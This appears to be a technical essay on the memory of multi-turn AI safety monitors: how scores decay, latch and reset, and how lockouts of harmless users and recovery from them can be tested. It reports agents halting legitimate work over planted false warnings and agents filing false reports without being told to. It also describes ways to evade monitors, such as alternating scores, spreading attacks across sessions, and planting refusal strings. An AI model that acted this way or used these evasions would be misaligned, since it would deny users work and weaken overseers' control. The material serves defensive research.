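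ReGuard switches at a single threshold, so the rule itself doesn't prevent flicker. The reported share of steps on which it intervened doesn't show whether flicker occurred, because one long intervention and many short ones could give the same share. It also detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail, so it often overestimated its ability to recover. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator with reliable information about outcomes. A simulator can measure distance to an obstacle or dollars over budget, but a chat has no comparable measure of how close it is to harm.

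Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, apply the same tradition to dialogue. Their system converts each message into a list of numbers and trains a network to predict how the conversation's hidden state changes from turn to turn. A second network estimates the probability that the next exchange will be unsafe and subtracts the probability of the most likely safe rating to get a score, h. The filter blocks a message if h + η is zero or more, where η is a small safety margin.

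In the learned model of the conversation, the assistant provably stays safe at every turn if, for all the messages a user might reasonably send, both the current state and the state that follows are safe against the worst next message. This guarantee applies to an actual chat only as far as the two networks are accurate and the assumed set of messages includes what people really type. Checking every possible message is impractical, so the method assumes that the attacks used in training are the worst ones.

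The test results show how much those assumptions matter. On GPT-4o, the filter reduced the success rates of three multi-turn attacks from 60.0% to 3.5%, from 56.5% to 26.0%, and from 72.5% to 32.5%. These are large improvements, but a guarantee that held in practice would have brought all three rates to zero.

The filter can also be extremely sensitive to its threshold. In a published example about heist films, h is −0.0010 and −0.0011 at the third and fourth messages, and +0.0002 at the message the filter blocks. The acceptable replacement scores −0.0009. With η at 0.001, the setting used for the GPT-4o results, the rule would also block the replacement. On Llama-3-8B, raising η from 0 to 0.001 cut the success rate of one attack from 12.0% to 4.0%, but also cut the model's score on a general knowledge exam from 64.5% to 46.7%, because the filter blocked harmless questions. Because the rule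 has only one threshold, it is likely to flicker when so many messages lie within a thousandth of the boundary.

On individual harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, the filter raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 0.4% to 2.6%. *BarrierSteer* (2026), a later method that also uses a learned safety boundary, has the same trade-off, since stronger steering improves resistance to attacks but rejects more harmless prompts. *BarrierSteer* also reports that attacks designed to defeat the active defence still partly succeed, even where ordinary attacks almost never do.

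None of these theorems rules out a lockout. Hu and colleagues define safety as staying within a set of acceptable responses, and an assistant that refused every message forever would satisfy that definition. Protecting harmless users requires a separate guarantee that normal service returns within a certain number of turns. The inequality for the leaky sum gives that guarantee only if the value of a is known, where a is the extra risk that a monitor assigns to harmless users because it has refused them. The studies of users' reactions described here did not measure a.

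## When and how should the monitor's memory be reset?

A designer can reset the monitor's memory to guarantee that a harmless user gets out of restricted mode. The designer then has to decide what triggers the reset, what it clears, who may authorise it, and what stays on record afterwards. The Claude API, which lets other companies' software use Anthropic's models, shows why it matters what a reset clears.

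### What to clear

Software that uses the Claude API sends the conversation so far with each new message, so after a classifier refusal, the refusals continue until the developer removes or rephrases the flagged turn or clears the history. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole history.

The refusals probably continue because the classifier processes the old text again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that users of the Claude apps who return to the stronger model after an automatic switch may be switched again if the original request is still in the conversation. Editing that request often helps.

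A monitor can therefore have two memories, the score and the transcript. Suppose the fraud officer's monitor uses the FinHarness rule, C(now) = max( s, 0.7 × C(before) ), and refuses at 0.5 or more. Unlike FinHarness, this monitor rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and s is the highest risk it finds. The pasted scam email scores 0.85 and everything else scores 0.

| What the operator clears | C at the next three messages | First message to get a normal answer |
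|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | never |
| The score only | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | never |
| The email only | 0.60, 0.42, 0.29 | 2nd |
| Both | 0, 0, 0 | 1st |

Clearing only the score doesn't help, because the monitor finds the email again at the next turn. Clearing only the email lowers the score slowly here, and wouldn't lower it at all if a latch held it at 0.85.

Deleting one message may also leave copies behind. The assistant may have quoted the email in its reply, or an agent may reopen the file that contained it. Clearing the whole history removes the quoted copy but also discards the officer's work. A less disruptive option would be to keep the email and record that a reviewer has approved that exact text, so that the classifier stops counting it. The approval would have to lapse if anyone changed the text.

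Anthropic now advises developers to retry a refused request on another Claude model instead of only resetting the context. Its *Stop reasons and fallback* reports that this usually produces a response. The API can retry automatically and choose the model according to the type of refusal. The exception is a request for the model's private reasoning, which requires the developer to change the prompt. Fallback doesn't reset anything, because the flagged text stays in the transcript.

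### What should trigger a reset?

The simplest trigger for a reset is time. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API's automatic fallback keeps a conversation on the fallback model for about an hour, which saves the developer from paying for attempts that would probably fail. After the hour, the API tries the stronger model again, but that model will probably refuse again if the flagged text is still in the conversation.

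The API identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from the earlier messages. Editing the flagged turn changes those messages, so it should release the latch at once, though Anthropic doesn't discuss this case. The routing is also "best-effort", so the API may try the stronger model again at any time.

A timer is predictable and needs no staff, but the passage of an hour is weak evidence of a user's intentions. The same objection applies to the limited lifetime of OpenAI's safety summaries.

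Starting a new chat clears both the transcript and any score that belongs to the session. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the context and start a new topic. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced the limits and explained that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

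Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even so, within days it raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Neowin's *Microsoft expands new Bing chat limits, with major improvements coming Thursday*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) reported that the limits were 10 and 120 by 8 March.

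Microsoft's rule was meant to keep the model coherent, not to detect misuse. If a safety monitor's memory were reset under the same rule, with five turns per session, a mistaken score could affect at most four later messages. The monitor would also lose track of any harm that took more than five turns to build up. Users with long, harmless tasks would have to start again even if the monitor had never suspected them. The daily limit relied on a separate memory, which starting a new topic didn't clear.

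Claude's ability to end a chat affects far fewer people. According to The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude can also end a chat when a user specifically asks it to. The Decoder's writer tried to provoke Claude into ending a chat, but it kept responding. If Claude ends a chat, the user can still open a new one or edit an earlier message.

Editing a message is the more selective reset because it keeps the conversation before that message. A monitor with a stored score should then restore C to its value just before that message. If C was 0.10 before the edited message and 0.85 after it, the new branch should start from 0.10. Otherwise, the user remains under suspicion for text that is no longer in the conversation. Restoring C requires the monitor to save it at every turn.

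### Resetting when the messages look harmless again

A monitor could also treat harmless messages as a sign that the danger has passed. The Clegg integrator, which *A Frequency-Domain Stability Method for Reset Systems* (2020) traces to 1958, similarly resets whenever its input crosses zero. In the heating system that ran all night with its plant off, a Clegg integrator would discard the accumulated total as soon as the room reached 21 °C.

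Engineers use such resets to make a controller respond sooner. When the input to an ordinary integrator swings steadily up and down, the output lags behind it by 90 degrees, or a quarter of a cycle. *Frequency Domain Design of a Reset-Based Filter* (2025) gives a lag of about 38 degrees for the Clegg integrator.

But resets can make a stable system unstable. Davó, Gouaisbaut and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential stability of a PI plus reset integrator controller*, simulated a simple process whose measurements reached the controller one time unit late. With an ordinary controller, the process settled at its target. When half of the controller's integral action came from an integrator that reset at every zero crossing, the process moved further and further from the target.

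Davó and colleagues restored the stability guarantee by limiting how often resets happened. If resets came at most one time unit apart, the simplest version of their test required them to be at least 0.94 units apart. A more detailed version reduced this minimum to 0.41. The test gives only a sufficient condition, so shorter gaps might also be safe.

Reset timing can be hard to analyse even for a machine with known equations. *Reset control systems* (2021) proves that the intervals between resets can form chaotic sequences, in which case one simple stability test no longer works.

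Copying Clegg's rule would cause a more obvious problem in a chat. In the monitor that adds s − 0.2 to C at each turn and refuses when C reaches 1, the amount added changes sign whenever a harmless message follows a risky one. If each change of sign reset C to zero, an attacker could alternate between messages scoring 0.7 and 0. C would then alternate between 0.5 and 0, and the assistant would never refuse.

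Without resets, C would be 0.5, 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and then 1.1, so the assistant would refuse the fifth message. With at least ten turns between resets, it would refuse the seventh. A minimum gap is therefore useful in a monitor as well, although its purpose there is to stop single harmless messages from repeatedly erasing the evidence.

### Who may authorise it?

In machine safety, a person must perform some resets. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an emergency stop to remain in force until someone specifically overrides it. Releasing the stop must not restart the machine "but only permit restarting". Restarting normally takes a separate, deliberate action, though a machine in automatic mode may restart without one if this creates no hazard.

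EN ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has similar rules for manual resets. As summarised in the documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, the operator must intend the reset and use a separate, manually operated device. All safety functions must be working, and the reset must not cause any action or hazard. A typical use is to acknowledge that people have left the area behind a protective device, according to IFA (2017), a report from a German institute for occupational safety.

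The equivalent in a chat would be for a reviewer to confirm a specific fact, for example that the fraud officer was quoting the scam and not attempting one. Lifting the restriction should then allow new requests without carrying out the blocked ones. If a monitor has blocked three transfers by a payments agent, releasing the agent should not send the money. Someone should have to request each transfer again.

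This differs from the usual practice after a software outage. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* suggests that an application could record failed requests and replay them when the service returns. Replaying them makes sense if the service caused the failure, but not if the requests may have caused it. Anthropic's rule for the Claude API is closer to the one for machines. When another model takes over partway through a reply, developers should keep the first model's text in the history but drop any calls it made to their own tools.

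Many resets don't need a reviewer. Claude API developers can delete the flagged turn, and Claude app users can switch back to the stronger model. This is reasonable because the classifier checks the conversation again afterwards, so a reset only allows another attempt. Repeated attempts can also cost money, because Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output if they concern biology, the development of competing AI models, or the extraction of private reasoning. Anthropic measures few false positives in these categories, and it charges for these refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

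Resets by the user are harder to justify when the restriction rests on a pattern across several messages. The stranger looking for the councillor asks questions that each seem innocent, so the history is the only evidence. If the stranger can delete the first two questions and continue, the monitor loses that evidence even though the stranger still has the answers. An operator could let users clear restrictions triggered by a single message and require a reviewer to clear the rest.

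The assistant should not be able to release itself. Similarly, the European Union's regulation on machines bars both operators and the machine itself from changing the machine's safety settings or rules where the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. But someone must have the authority to release the assistant, and nobody does in LoopHarness because it lacks a clearance step.

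Repeated resets are a poor solution for people whose work regularly triggers false alarms. Anthropic lets organizations apply for verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, which give approved users access with fewer restrictions or to more capable models. This moves the decision from the session to the organization, which can provide more evidence than a user's own explanation. Opus 5.5 is not currently available in the cybersecurity programme, so this doesn't help everyone.

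### What should remain afterwards?

A problem is hard to learn from if the reset erases all record of it. The Claude API returns a refusal as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only errors will miss it. Anthropic therefore advises tracking refusals separately. Its sample code for resetting a conversation prints one line and discards the messages, so a developer who copies it without adding a log cannot find out later which message caused the refusal.

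The log of turn scores proposed earlier should also record who authorised each reset, when, why, and what it cleared. If reviewers release the fraud officer three times in a week and give the same reason each time, the operator can see from the log that the scorer needs correcting. The log should not feed back into C, or the old suspicion would return after the reset.

Records also need limits on how they are used and how long they are kept. For machines with self-evolving behavior, the European Union's regulation requires data on safety-related decisions to remain available for one year. Records of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. Both kinds of record may be used only to show a national authority that the machine complies with the rules. Chat logs are more personal than machine logs, so an operator has at least as much reason to define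 who may read them and why.

Keeping a conversation on its fallback model requires very little data. Anthropic stores only the hash and the name of the model, not the messages. The hash is enough to recognise the same conversation, but a reviewer could not use it to decide whether a restriction was fair.

### A staged release

A reset can restore service in stages. Software engineers use a circuit breaker when an application depends on a remote service that may fail. In the version Microsoft describes, requests pass normally while the breaker is "closed". After too many recent failures, it becomes "open" and rejects every request immediately. When a timer expires, the breaker becomes "half-open" and lets a few trial requests through. If they succeed, the breaker closes and its failure count returns to zero. If any fails, it opens again and the timer restarts.

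If the timer allows trial requests too soon, the breaker can fluctuate between states, and if it allows them too late, the breaker keeps rejecting requests after the fault has gone. Microsoft suggests starting with a wait of a few seconds and increasing it if the fault persists. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* warns that later failed calls must not keep extending the wait. In a chat, that mistake would lock out anyone who kept rephrasing a refused question. Both companies recommend letting administrators override the breaker manually.

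The following design applies these ideas to the monitor that adds s − 0.2 to C at each turn, never lets C fall below zero, and restricts the assistant when C reaches 1. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the design assumes that the scorer reads only the current message.

| Stage | What the assistant does | What leads to the next stage | What sends the user back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Refuses requests and asks what the user meant | Three turns, or a reviewer's release | Further attempts go into the log but don't extend the wait |
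| Trial | Answers only messages that score below 0.3 | Three such answers in a row | A score of 0.5 or more brings back restricted mode, now for six turns; a score from 0.3 up to 0.5 gets a refusal and restarts the count |
| Normal | Answers as usual, with C starting again from 0 | – | C reaches 1 |

The programmer who asks ten versions of the question about killing a process, each scoring 0.7, gets an answer to the first. The second brings C to 1, so the assistant refuses it and the next two. The fifth arrives during the trial stage and brings back restricted mode for six turns, through the tenth message. The programmer then changes the subject, gets normal answers to three harmless messages, and returns to normal mode at the fourth.

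The wait depends on when the programmer stops. If they had changed the subject after the fifth attempt, the assistant would have refused five harmless messages before answering the sixth. That is the longest wait in this design for someone whose later messages all score below 0.3. A reviewer could end the wait sooner, but the programmer would still have to ask the old question again to get an answer.

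The trial stage reduces how many answers an attacker gets by repeating risky requests. If the monitor instead reset C to zero after three restricted turns and went straight back to normal, an attacker who sent ten messages scoring 0.7 would get answers to the first, fifth and ninth. With the trial stage, the attacker gets an answer only to the first. However, an attacker who sends three harmless messages after the tenth can get another risky request answered in normal mode. With the score clamped at 1.2, the attacker needed four harmless messages, so the staged release is no better than clamping at stopping a patient attacker.

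The comparison with circuit breakers is weak here because an attacker, unlike a remote service, can easily fake good behavior during the trial by asking three harmless questions. Passing the trial is therefore only slight evidence of good intentions. The trial stage is useful mainly because it limits what the assistant may disclose while the user's intent is still uncertain.

The trial stage can also keep an honest user restricted indefinitely. A nurse whose ordinary questions about drug doses score 0.3 would never get three low-risk answers in a row. The operator could send the log to a reviewer after ten turns in the trial stage and return the user to normal mode if nobody objects within a fixed time. For the most dangerous subjects, the operator might prefer to wait for the reviewer, but the length of the restriction would then depend on how many reviewers are available.

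## How can an adversary exploit the monitor's memory?

If the monitor's score decays over time, an adversary who has triggered a restriction can wait for it to fall. They can also exploit the monitor's memory more actively by raising another person's score, building up credit for themselves, spreading an activity over several sessions, or changing the stored record.

### Locking somebody else out

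Websites had this problem long before chatbots did. Locking an account after several wrong passwords makes guessing harder, but it also lets anyone who knows the account name lock the owner out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. MITRE's *CWE-645*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes an example on eBay, which displayed the highest bidder's user name. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could lock that bidder out by entering three wrong passwords, then place a bid the victim couldn't answer.

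Anyone could add to the bidder's count of failed logins. MITRE suggests considering the device's network address as well as the login name, so that failed logins from one address need not block a login from another.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, says a service must disable a password or code generator after 100 consecutive failed attempts to use it on one account. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and NIST chose the limit to balance that risk against the trouble of recovering an account. To protect legitimate users from deliberate lockouts, a service may also add a bot-detection test, impose waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, or look for unusual locations and timing. After a successful login, it should disregard the earlier failures.

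A chat monitor could copy the growing waits that login systems impose after failed attempts, as long as the waits have a maximum. Clearing the count of failures after one success wouldn't suit a chat monitor, because a correct password is strong evidence of who is typing, while one harmless message is weak evidence of good intentions.

An outsider usually can't type into someone else's chat, but may be able to write something that the assistant reads. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* documents a case involving a test string that made Claude refuse, which Anthropic had published so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. If someone put the string in a support ticket, a wiki page or a tool's output, any Claude-based application that read it could stop working until someone removed the string from the conversation history. Anthropic had fixed this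 by May 2026.

The same string could also stop an automated compliance check. Frichette recommends falling back on a fixed rule or a person when the model refuses, and watching for sudden rises in refusals.

### Whose score should a warning raise?

An attacker may not need a special string. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) put false compliance warnings into documents that AI agents had to read for legitimate tasks. Xiao tested three models on 51 tasks, each with and without the warning. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without the warning but not with it.

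| Model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Under both sets of instructions, Gemini completed 96% of the tasks that contained no warnings, so a test on ordinary work would have missed the problem. In one published transcript, DeepSeek's agent noted that the document's official record marked it as approved and unrestricted, but still treated the warning as correct.

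Xiao then labelled each record with the trustworthiness of its source. The agents had to check any warning from an unverified source against official records or the document's own content before stopping work. On 15 document-analysis tasks with false warnings, completion rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100% for Gemini, from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. With ordinary instructions, Gemini completed 100%, DeepSeek 80% and GPT-5.4 67%, so much of this gain only undoes the damage from the cautious instructions. On 16 publishing tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.4 completed fewer with the check than with ordinary instructions.

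The check is only as reliable as the official records. Forged trust labels made little difference in document analysis, because the agents could still consult those records. When Xiao altered the records as well, the agents stopped in at least 93% of cases, which was the right response given the altered records. The experiment also supplied the trust labels ready-made, so it doesn't show how a real service would establish where a text came from. Even with the check, each model disclosed planted personal data in one to three of seven cases in the publishing tests.

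Xiao's agents had no session score, but a monitor can make the same mistake. The fraud officer's score rose to 0.85 because of words a scammer wrote. A monitor could instead keep a separate score for each source. The email's score would rise to 0.85, and the assistant would refuse to follow any instructions in it. The officer's score would not change, and their next question would carry no warning label.

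This design is an inference from Xiao's results. If text in a file never counted against the user, a user could put a harmful request in a file and disown it, so the monitor would still have to score anything the user asks the assistant to do with that text. The officer's score would stay the same if they asked for a description of the scam email and rise if they asked the assistant to send it to 500 customers, though a classifier will sometimes confuse the two kinds of request.

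LoopHarness, the defence for agents that run in loops, already checks sources when work arrives. A work item's claimed trust level may not exceed what its delivery channel supports. But LoopHarness combines the evidence from all items into one score for the whole loop, and a forged claim of origin is one of the events that latch that score. Under the published rules, an outsider who can only submit work could apparently restrict the agent's other tasks. Separate scores would confine the restriction to the outsider's items.

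Other participants can also raise someone's score by reporting them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated groups of competing AI agents that could report rivals for breaking the rules. Half the agents in each group were badly behaved. Some of these had only been given extra training on bad advice and insecure code, yet they filed false reports without being told to. When every report led to the target's removal, well-behaved agents disappeared nearly as fast as these agents in two of the three simulated environments.

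### Credit for good behaviour

A good reputation can also protect someone who intends to misuse it. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) uses the term "oscillation" for building a good reputation and then exploiting it, possibly in cycles. An adversary can build up similar credit in a session score if the score has no floor or depends on the share of turns that look suspicious. A service can also create such credit deliberately by relaxing its limits for accounts with a clean record.

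Prost's remedy is to make reputation slower to earn than to lose. Prost also recommends recording confidence separately from the score, because a newcomer and someone with a long, mixed record can have the same average. Prost's system is only a design with simulations on synthetic data, so the support for these rules comes mainly from argument and earlier research.

Ye and Steinhardt tested a version of slow gain and fast loss. They gave each agent a reliability score as a reporter, so that reports from unreliable agents counted for less. If v is the number of reports that a checking model upheld and f the number it rejected, the simplest score is

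reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here, an agent can offset each false report with a valid one. Replacing f with 3f makes false reports count three times as much, but an agent whose reports are half false still settles at 0.25 and drops no further if it continues. In the last version, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on, so no fixed mixture of valid and false reports is stable.

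The table applies the three formulas to two reporters, one who is wrong half the time and one who is honest but wrong 5% of the time.

| Cost of a false report | Half false, 20 reports | Half false, 200 reports | 5% false, 200 reports | 5% false, 2,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a valid one | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Three times as much | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Rising with each false report | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

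The rising penalty did best or second best in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tried, but their simulations lasted only 15 rounds. The last two columns show that over more rounds the rule would also ruin an honest reporter who makes occasional mistakes, because the penalty grows without limit, like the uncapped sum that kept the programmer waiting for 21 turns. A long-running system would need a cap or a way to forget old errors.

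Ye and Steinhardt also tried removing any agent whose report the checking model rejected. This harsher rule performed best in five of the 12 combinations, mostly where the bad agents had instructions to abuse the reporting system. In another combination, it did worse than removing agents at random, because it removed agents for honest mistakes as well as for deliberate abuse.

A chat service that wants to reward a clean record could limit both the size of the reward and how fast users earn it. For example, it could raise the refusal threshold from 1.0 by 0.01 a day, up to 1.3, and cancel the whole increase after a confirmed violation. Earning the full credit would take 30 days. Counting days makes sense because a program can easily send thousands of harmless messages. Prost similarly argues for limits based on human time. This approach disadvantages new users, who start with no credit, and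 anyone who loses a month's credit by mistake.

### Activity spread across sessions

Harsh losses of reputation encourage people to abandon a damaged identity and start again, which Prost calls whitewashing. These losses work only if a new identity is worth less than a damaged one. Under a session-level monitor, a new chat is worth more to an adversary than one with a raised score, because the new chat's score starts at zero.

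Reputation systems respond by distrusting newcomers, so even honest newcomers have to earn trust. A chat service that did the same would start every new conversation with restrictions because of a few abusive users. Keeping the memory with the account, as OpenAI's safety summaries do across chats, avoids those restrictions but requires the service to store more about everyone. It also helps little if users can open new accounts for free.

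Repeated attempts can give an adversary a good chance of succeeding at least once, even when each attempt is unlikely to work. Wu and colleagues calculate that if every attempt has at least a 5% chance of success, whatever happened before, then the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is at least 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. They add that this assumption fails for a filter that always blocks the same text. In their own tests, attacks on an agent with only per-round safeguards succeeded 2.9% of the time over five rounds and 6.2% of the time over both ten and twenty.

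They also prove that in some cases no monitor can help. Consider everything that the monitor sees during a session of N rounds, including any old material that the system recalls:

V₁, V₂, …, V_N

Suppose these whole sequences have exactly the same probability distribution in attacks as in harmless sessions. The monitor's alarm depends only on its input, and perhaps on random choices unrelated to whether the session is an attack, so it must go off at the same rate in both. A monitor that catches 90% of these attacks would therefore also stop 90% of harmless sessions. A more capable model would do no better with the same input.

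The condition is very strong because the sequences have to match as wholes. It doesn't follow from each message looking harmless, or from the monitor clearing its memory after every round. Many people ask which evening a running club trains, but few first ask where a particular councillor lives. A monitor that processes all the questions together can use this unusual combination to do better than chance. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their test with a payload split across rounds meets the condition.

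A weaker version is more realistic. If the stranger asks each question in a separate, ordinary-looking chat, a monitor that judges chats separately will flag them no more often than harmless ones. Reading the stranger's chats together could reveal the pattern.

Where the full condition does hold, storing a longer transcript doesn't help, because the stored history is also the same in both groups. The monitor needs evidence from outside the transcript, such as a record of who authorized a task. Wu and colleagues show that if some check on such records always succeeds in attacks and never in harmless sessions, a monitor that uses it makes no errors. That follows from the assumption, so finding such a check is the difficult part. For an agent, the operator's own authorization records may provide one. For a chat, the nearest equivalents are account histories and links between accounts, which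 are less conclusive and more intrusive.

### Tampering with the stored record

All of these defences assume that the monitor's memory is intact. LoopHarness protects its log by giving each entry a tag:

tag(j) = HMAC( key; j, entry(j), tag(j − 1) )

HMAC is a standard function that turns data and a secret key into a short code, called a tag, which nobody can feasibly produce without the key. If an intruder changes an entry, its tag no longer matches, and the intruder can't compute a new one. Each tag also depends on the one before it, so inserting or reordering entries causes a mismatch too.

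Deleting the most recent entries would leave a shorter chain in which every tag is still valid. LoopHarness therefore saves checkpoints that authenticate the log's length, the session score and the other counters, and verifies them at the start of every round. If it has to restore an earlier log, it keeps the current counters, so an intruder can't lower the score by forcing a restoration.

Wu and colleagues prove that the next check will almost certainly detect a change if the intruder doesn't have the key, can't forge the codes, and can't delete old checkpoints. The proof doesn't cover deleting entries written since the last checkpoint, which leaves a gap of one round. In a test that altered saved content after a simulated crash, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time with this protection and 96.0% without it.

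A valid tag proves that an entry is unchanged, but the entry may still be false. A safety note that wrongly suggests a novelist wants to poison a patient would still pass authentication. LoopHarness requires signed authorization to raise an entry's trust level and lets the agent read only trusted entries. This limits what an outsider can plant, but it doesn't correct errors from a trusted source.

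Authentication is harder to apply to a chat transcript because developers can often change the history before the model sees it, as they can with the Claude API. An operator could keep the session score on its own server and add tags to the messages to reveal edits. But developers and users also edit messages for good reasons, such as recovering from a mistaken refusal, so an edit alone isn't evidence of an attack. And if a system halts whenever its records fail a check, an intruder who can only damage a file can still stop the service.

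### A limit on the damage

LoopHarness also limits how much an attacker can do before the system stops. Wu and colleagues count unauthorized actions that nobody can undo, such as transfers, emails sent outside the organization, and deletions. Fixed rules can recognize some of these from the system's records. Others satisfy every rule even though the operator would have objected. The expected total is at most

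B + m − 1 + m / δ

Here B is the number of recognized actions at which the loop halts, and m is the largest number of irreversible actions possible in one round. δ is the lowest probability that a checking model catches a round containing an unauthorized action the rules missed.

The first part is B + m − 1 because the count is at most B − 1 at the last check before the halt, and at most m more actions can follow before the next check. The second part covers the actions that the rules missed. Each round with such an action has a probability of at least δ of ending the loop, so on average there are at most 1/δ such rounds, with at most m actions in each.

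With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 4 + 4 = 8 actions, whether the session lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. With δ = 0.1, the bound rises to 24. Either number could be unacceptable if the actions are large bank transfers.

The bound needs three assumptions. Every irreversible action must pass through one gate that counts it and limits the number per round. The counter must never fall, even after a restart. And δ must hold for every possible history, including those created by an attacker who knows the system. The last assumption is the hardest to verify. Wu and colleagues tried 18 attack variants that adapted to the defence, and none ultimately succeeded. In the least favourable variant, the system countered 50.8% of attempts, or 39.2% when the checking model took the same role as the model it was checking. They warn that these rates don't directly estimate δ, because they cover all attempted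 attacks and not only the rounds to which the definition applies.

The proof doesn't use the latch, so the bound doesn't support permanent suspicion. The bound also covers only one session, so an attacker who can start another gets a new allowance. In a chat, few harmful answers break a rule that a program can check, so only the second part would be much use. If a monitor caught each harmful answer with a probability of at least 0.5 and then ended the chat, each chat would contain at most two harmful answers on average.

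In the main experiment, attacks succeeded in 0.1% of 1,000 episodes with LoopHarness, against 88.4% to 97.6% with the baselines. LoopHarness also completed 96.9% of the matching harmless tasks. The gap in attack success is wide partly because Wu and colleagues designed each of the five kinds of attack to break a rule that a particular LoopHarness component enforces. The baselines mostly lacked the records needed to detect these violations. Removing the component that enforces a rule raised the success rate of the corresponding kind of attack by 96.0 to 97.5 percentage points.

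A separate experiment used attacks that left evidence within a single round, on tasks not used for tuning. LoopHarness reduced the attack success rate from 6.2% to 0% over ten rounds. This result is probably a better guide to what LoopHarness adds when an agent's existing safeguards can already detect some sign of the attack.

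## How can path dependence and recovery be tested?

To find out how a monitor's memory affects harmless users, a tester has to vary the history of a conversation and see what changes. Attack success rates, like those for LoopHarness, don't measure this effect. The four tests below follow from the arithmetic in earlier sections, not from a published protocol.

### Four tests

In a prefix test, the tester sends the same final message after several openings and compares the monitor's decisions. Suppose the message is "How do banks usually word a warning to customers?" The opening could be an empty chat, a chat about holiday plans, the fraud officer's pasted scam email, or a chat in which someone is openly writing a scam. Readers who haven't seen the monitor's decisions judge which openings should change the decision. The tester then reports how often the decision changed when it shouldn't have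 (distortion) and how often it stayed the same when it should have changed (missed evidence). Sending the message several times after the same opening shows how much the scorer varies by chance. Jordan's experiment with different openings was a test of this kind, but it tested assistants, not monitors.

An order test gives the monitor the same messages in several orders, always keeping the last message in place. Each reply moves with its question, and the tester uses only orders that still make sense. For example, questions about train times and a recipe can swap places, but "make it shorter" has to follow the text it refers to. The test measures the share of conversations in which some reordering changes the monitor's decision on the last message. People need to read the conversations here too, because order is sometimes evidence and a changed decision may be correct.

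To measure recovery, a tester first triggers a false alarm by sending a harmless message that the scorer rates as harmful, such as the question about killing a process. The tester then sends harmless messages that would get normal answers in a fresh chat. The recovery time is the number of these follow-up messages up to and including the first that gets a normal answer. If the monitor switches back and forth between allowing and preventing normal answers, the tester could require three normal answers in a row.

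Suppose a tester does this in ten sessions, with 20 follow-up messages in each. Eight sessions recover, after 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 9 messages, and the other two (20%) are still restricted after all 20. The median recovery time across all ten is 4 messages. Averaging only the eight that recovered would give 4.1 messages and leave out the two possible lockouts.

The follow-up messages should imitate different reactions, including changing the subject, rewording the refused question and complaining. In the earlier leaky-sum example, an extra 0.02 on every restricted turn was enough to prevent release. A test would miss that lockout if every user politely changed the subject. To isolate the update rule, the tester can trigger the alarm by writing a high score directly into the monitor, but a real misread message is a tougher test for a monitor that rereads the transcript.

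In a length test, the tester runs long harmless conversations and records the turn at which each one first triggers a false alarm. The tester then calculates the share of sessions with at least one false alarm by turns 5, 10, 20 and 50. This share grows even if the monitor has no memory, because every message is another chance for a mistake. But if mistakes are independent and equally likely at every turn, a session with no alarm so far is as likely to get one at turn 40 as at turn 4. If that chance is higher in later turns, it suggests that the conversation's history is adding to the risk.

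Short tests can miss false alarms that build up over a long session. With the plain sum, harmless messages scoring 0.1 each reached a threshold of 2 at the twentieth message. An eight-turn test of that monitor would record no false alarms, while a fifty-turn test would record one in every session.

### CRA-Bench

Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench to test whether a detector can separate harmful sessions from harmless ones of the same length. It has 1,200 sessions, each with eight user messages. Half the sessions are harmful, and the other half are harmless counterparts on matching topics. In the harmful sessions, the user splits up a forbidden procedure, wears down the assistant's refusals or collects facts about a person. A larger set of 2,000 sessions adds attacks that use role-play to gradually loosen the assistant's limits and attacks that bury harmful requests among long harmless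 ones.

The sessions come from templates, so a detector could learn the wording instead of the pattern. To check for this, Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of every template and repeated the tests. The table shows the AUROC, and the false alarm rate at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of harmful sessions. CRA-Net is their small trained network, and CRA-Net DA is a version trained to ignore features that reveal which kind of attack a session contains.

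| Detector | AUROC, original wording | AUROC, paraphrased | False alarms, original wording | False alarms, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.8% | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

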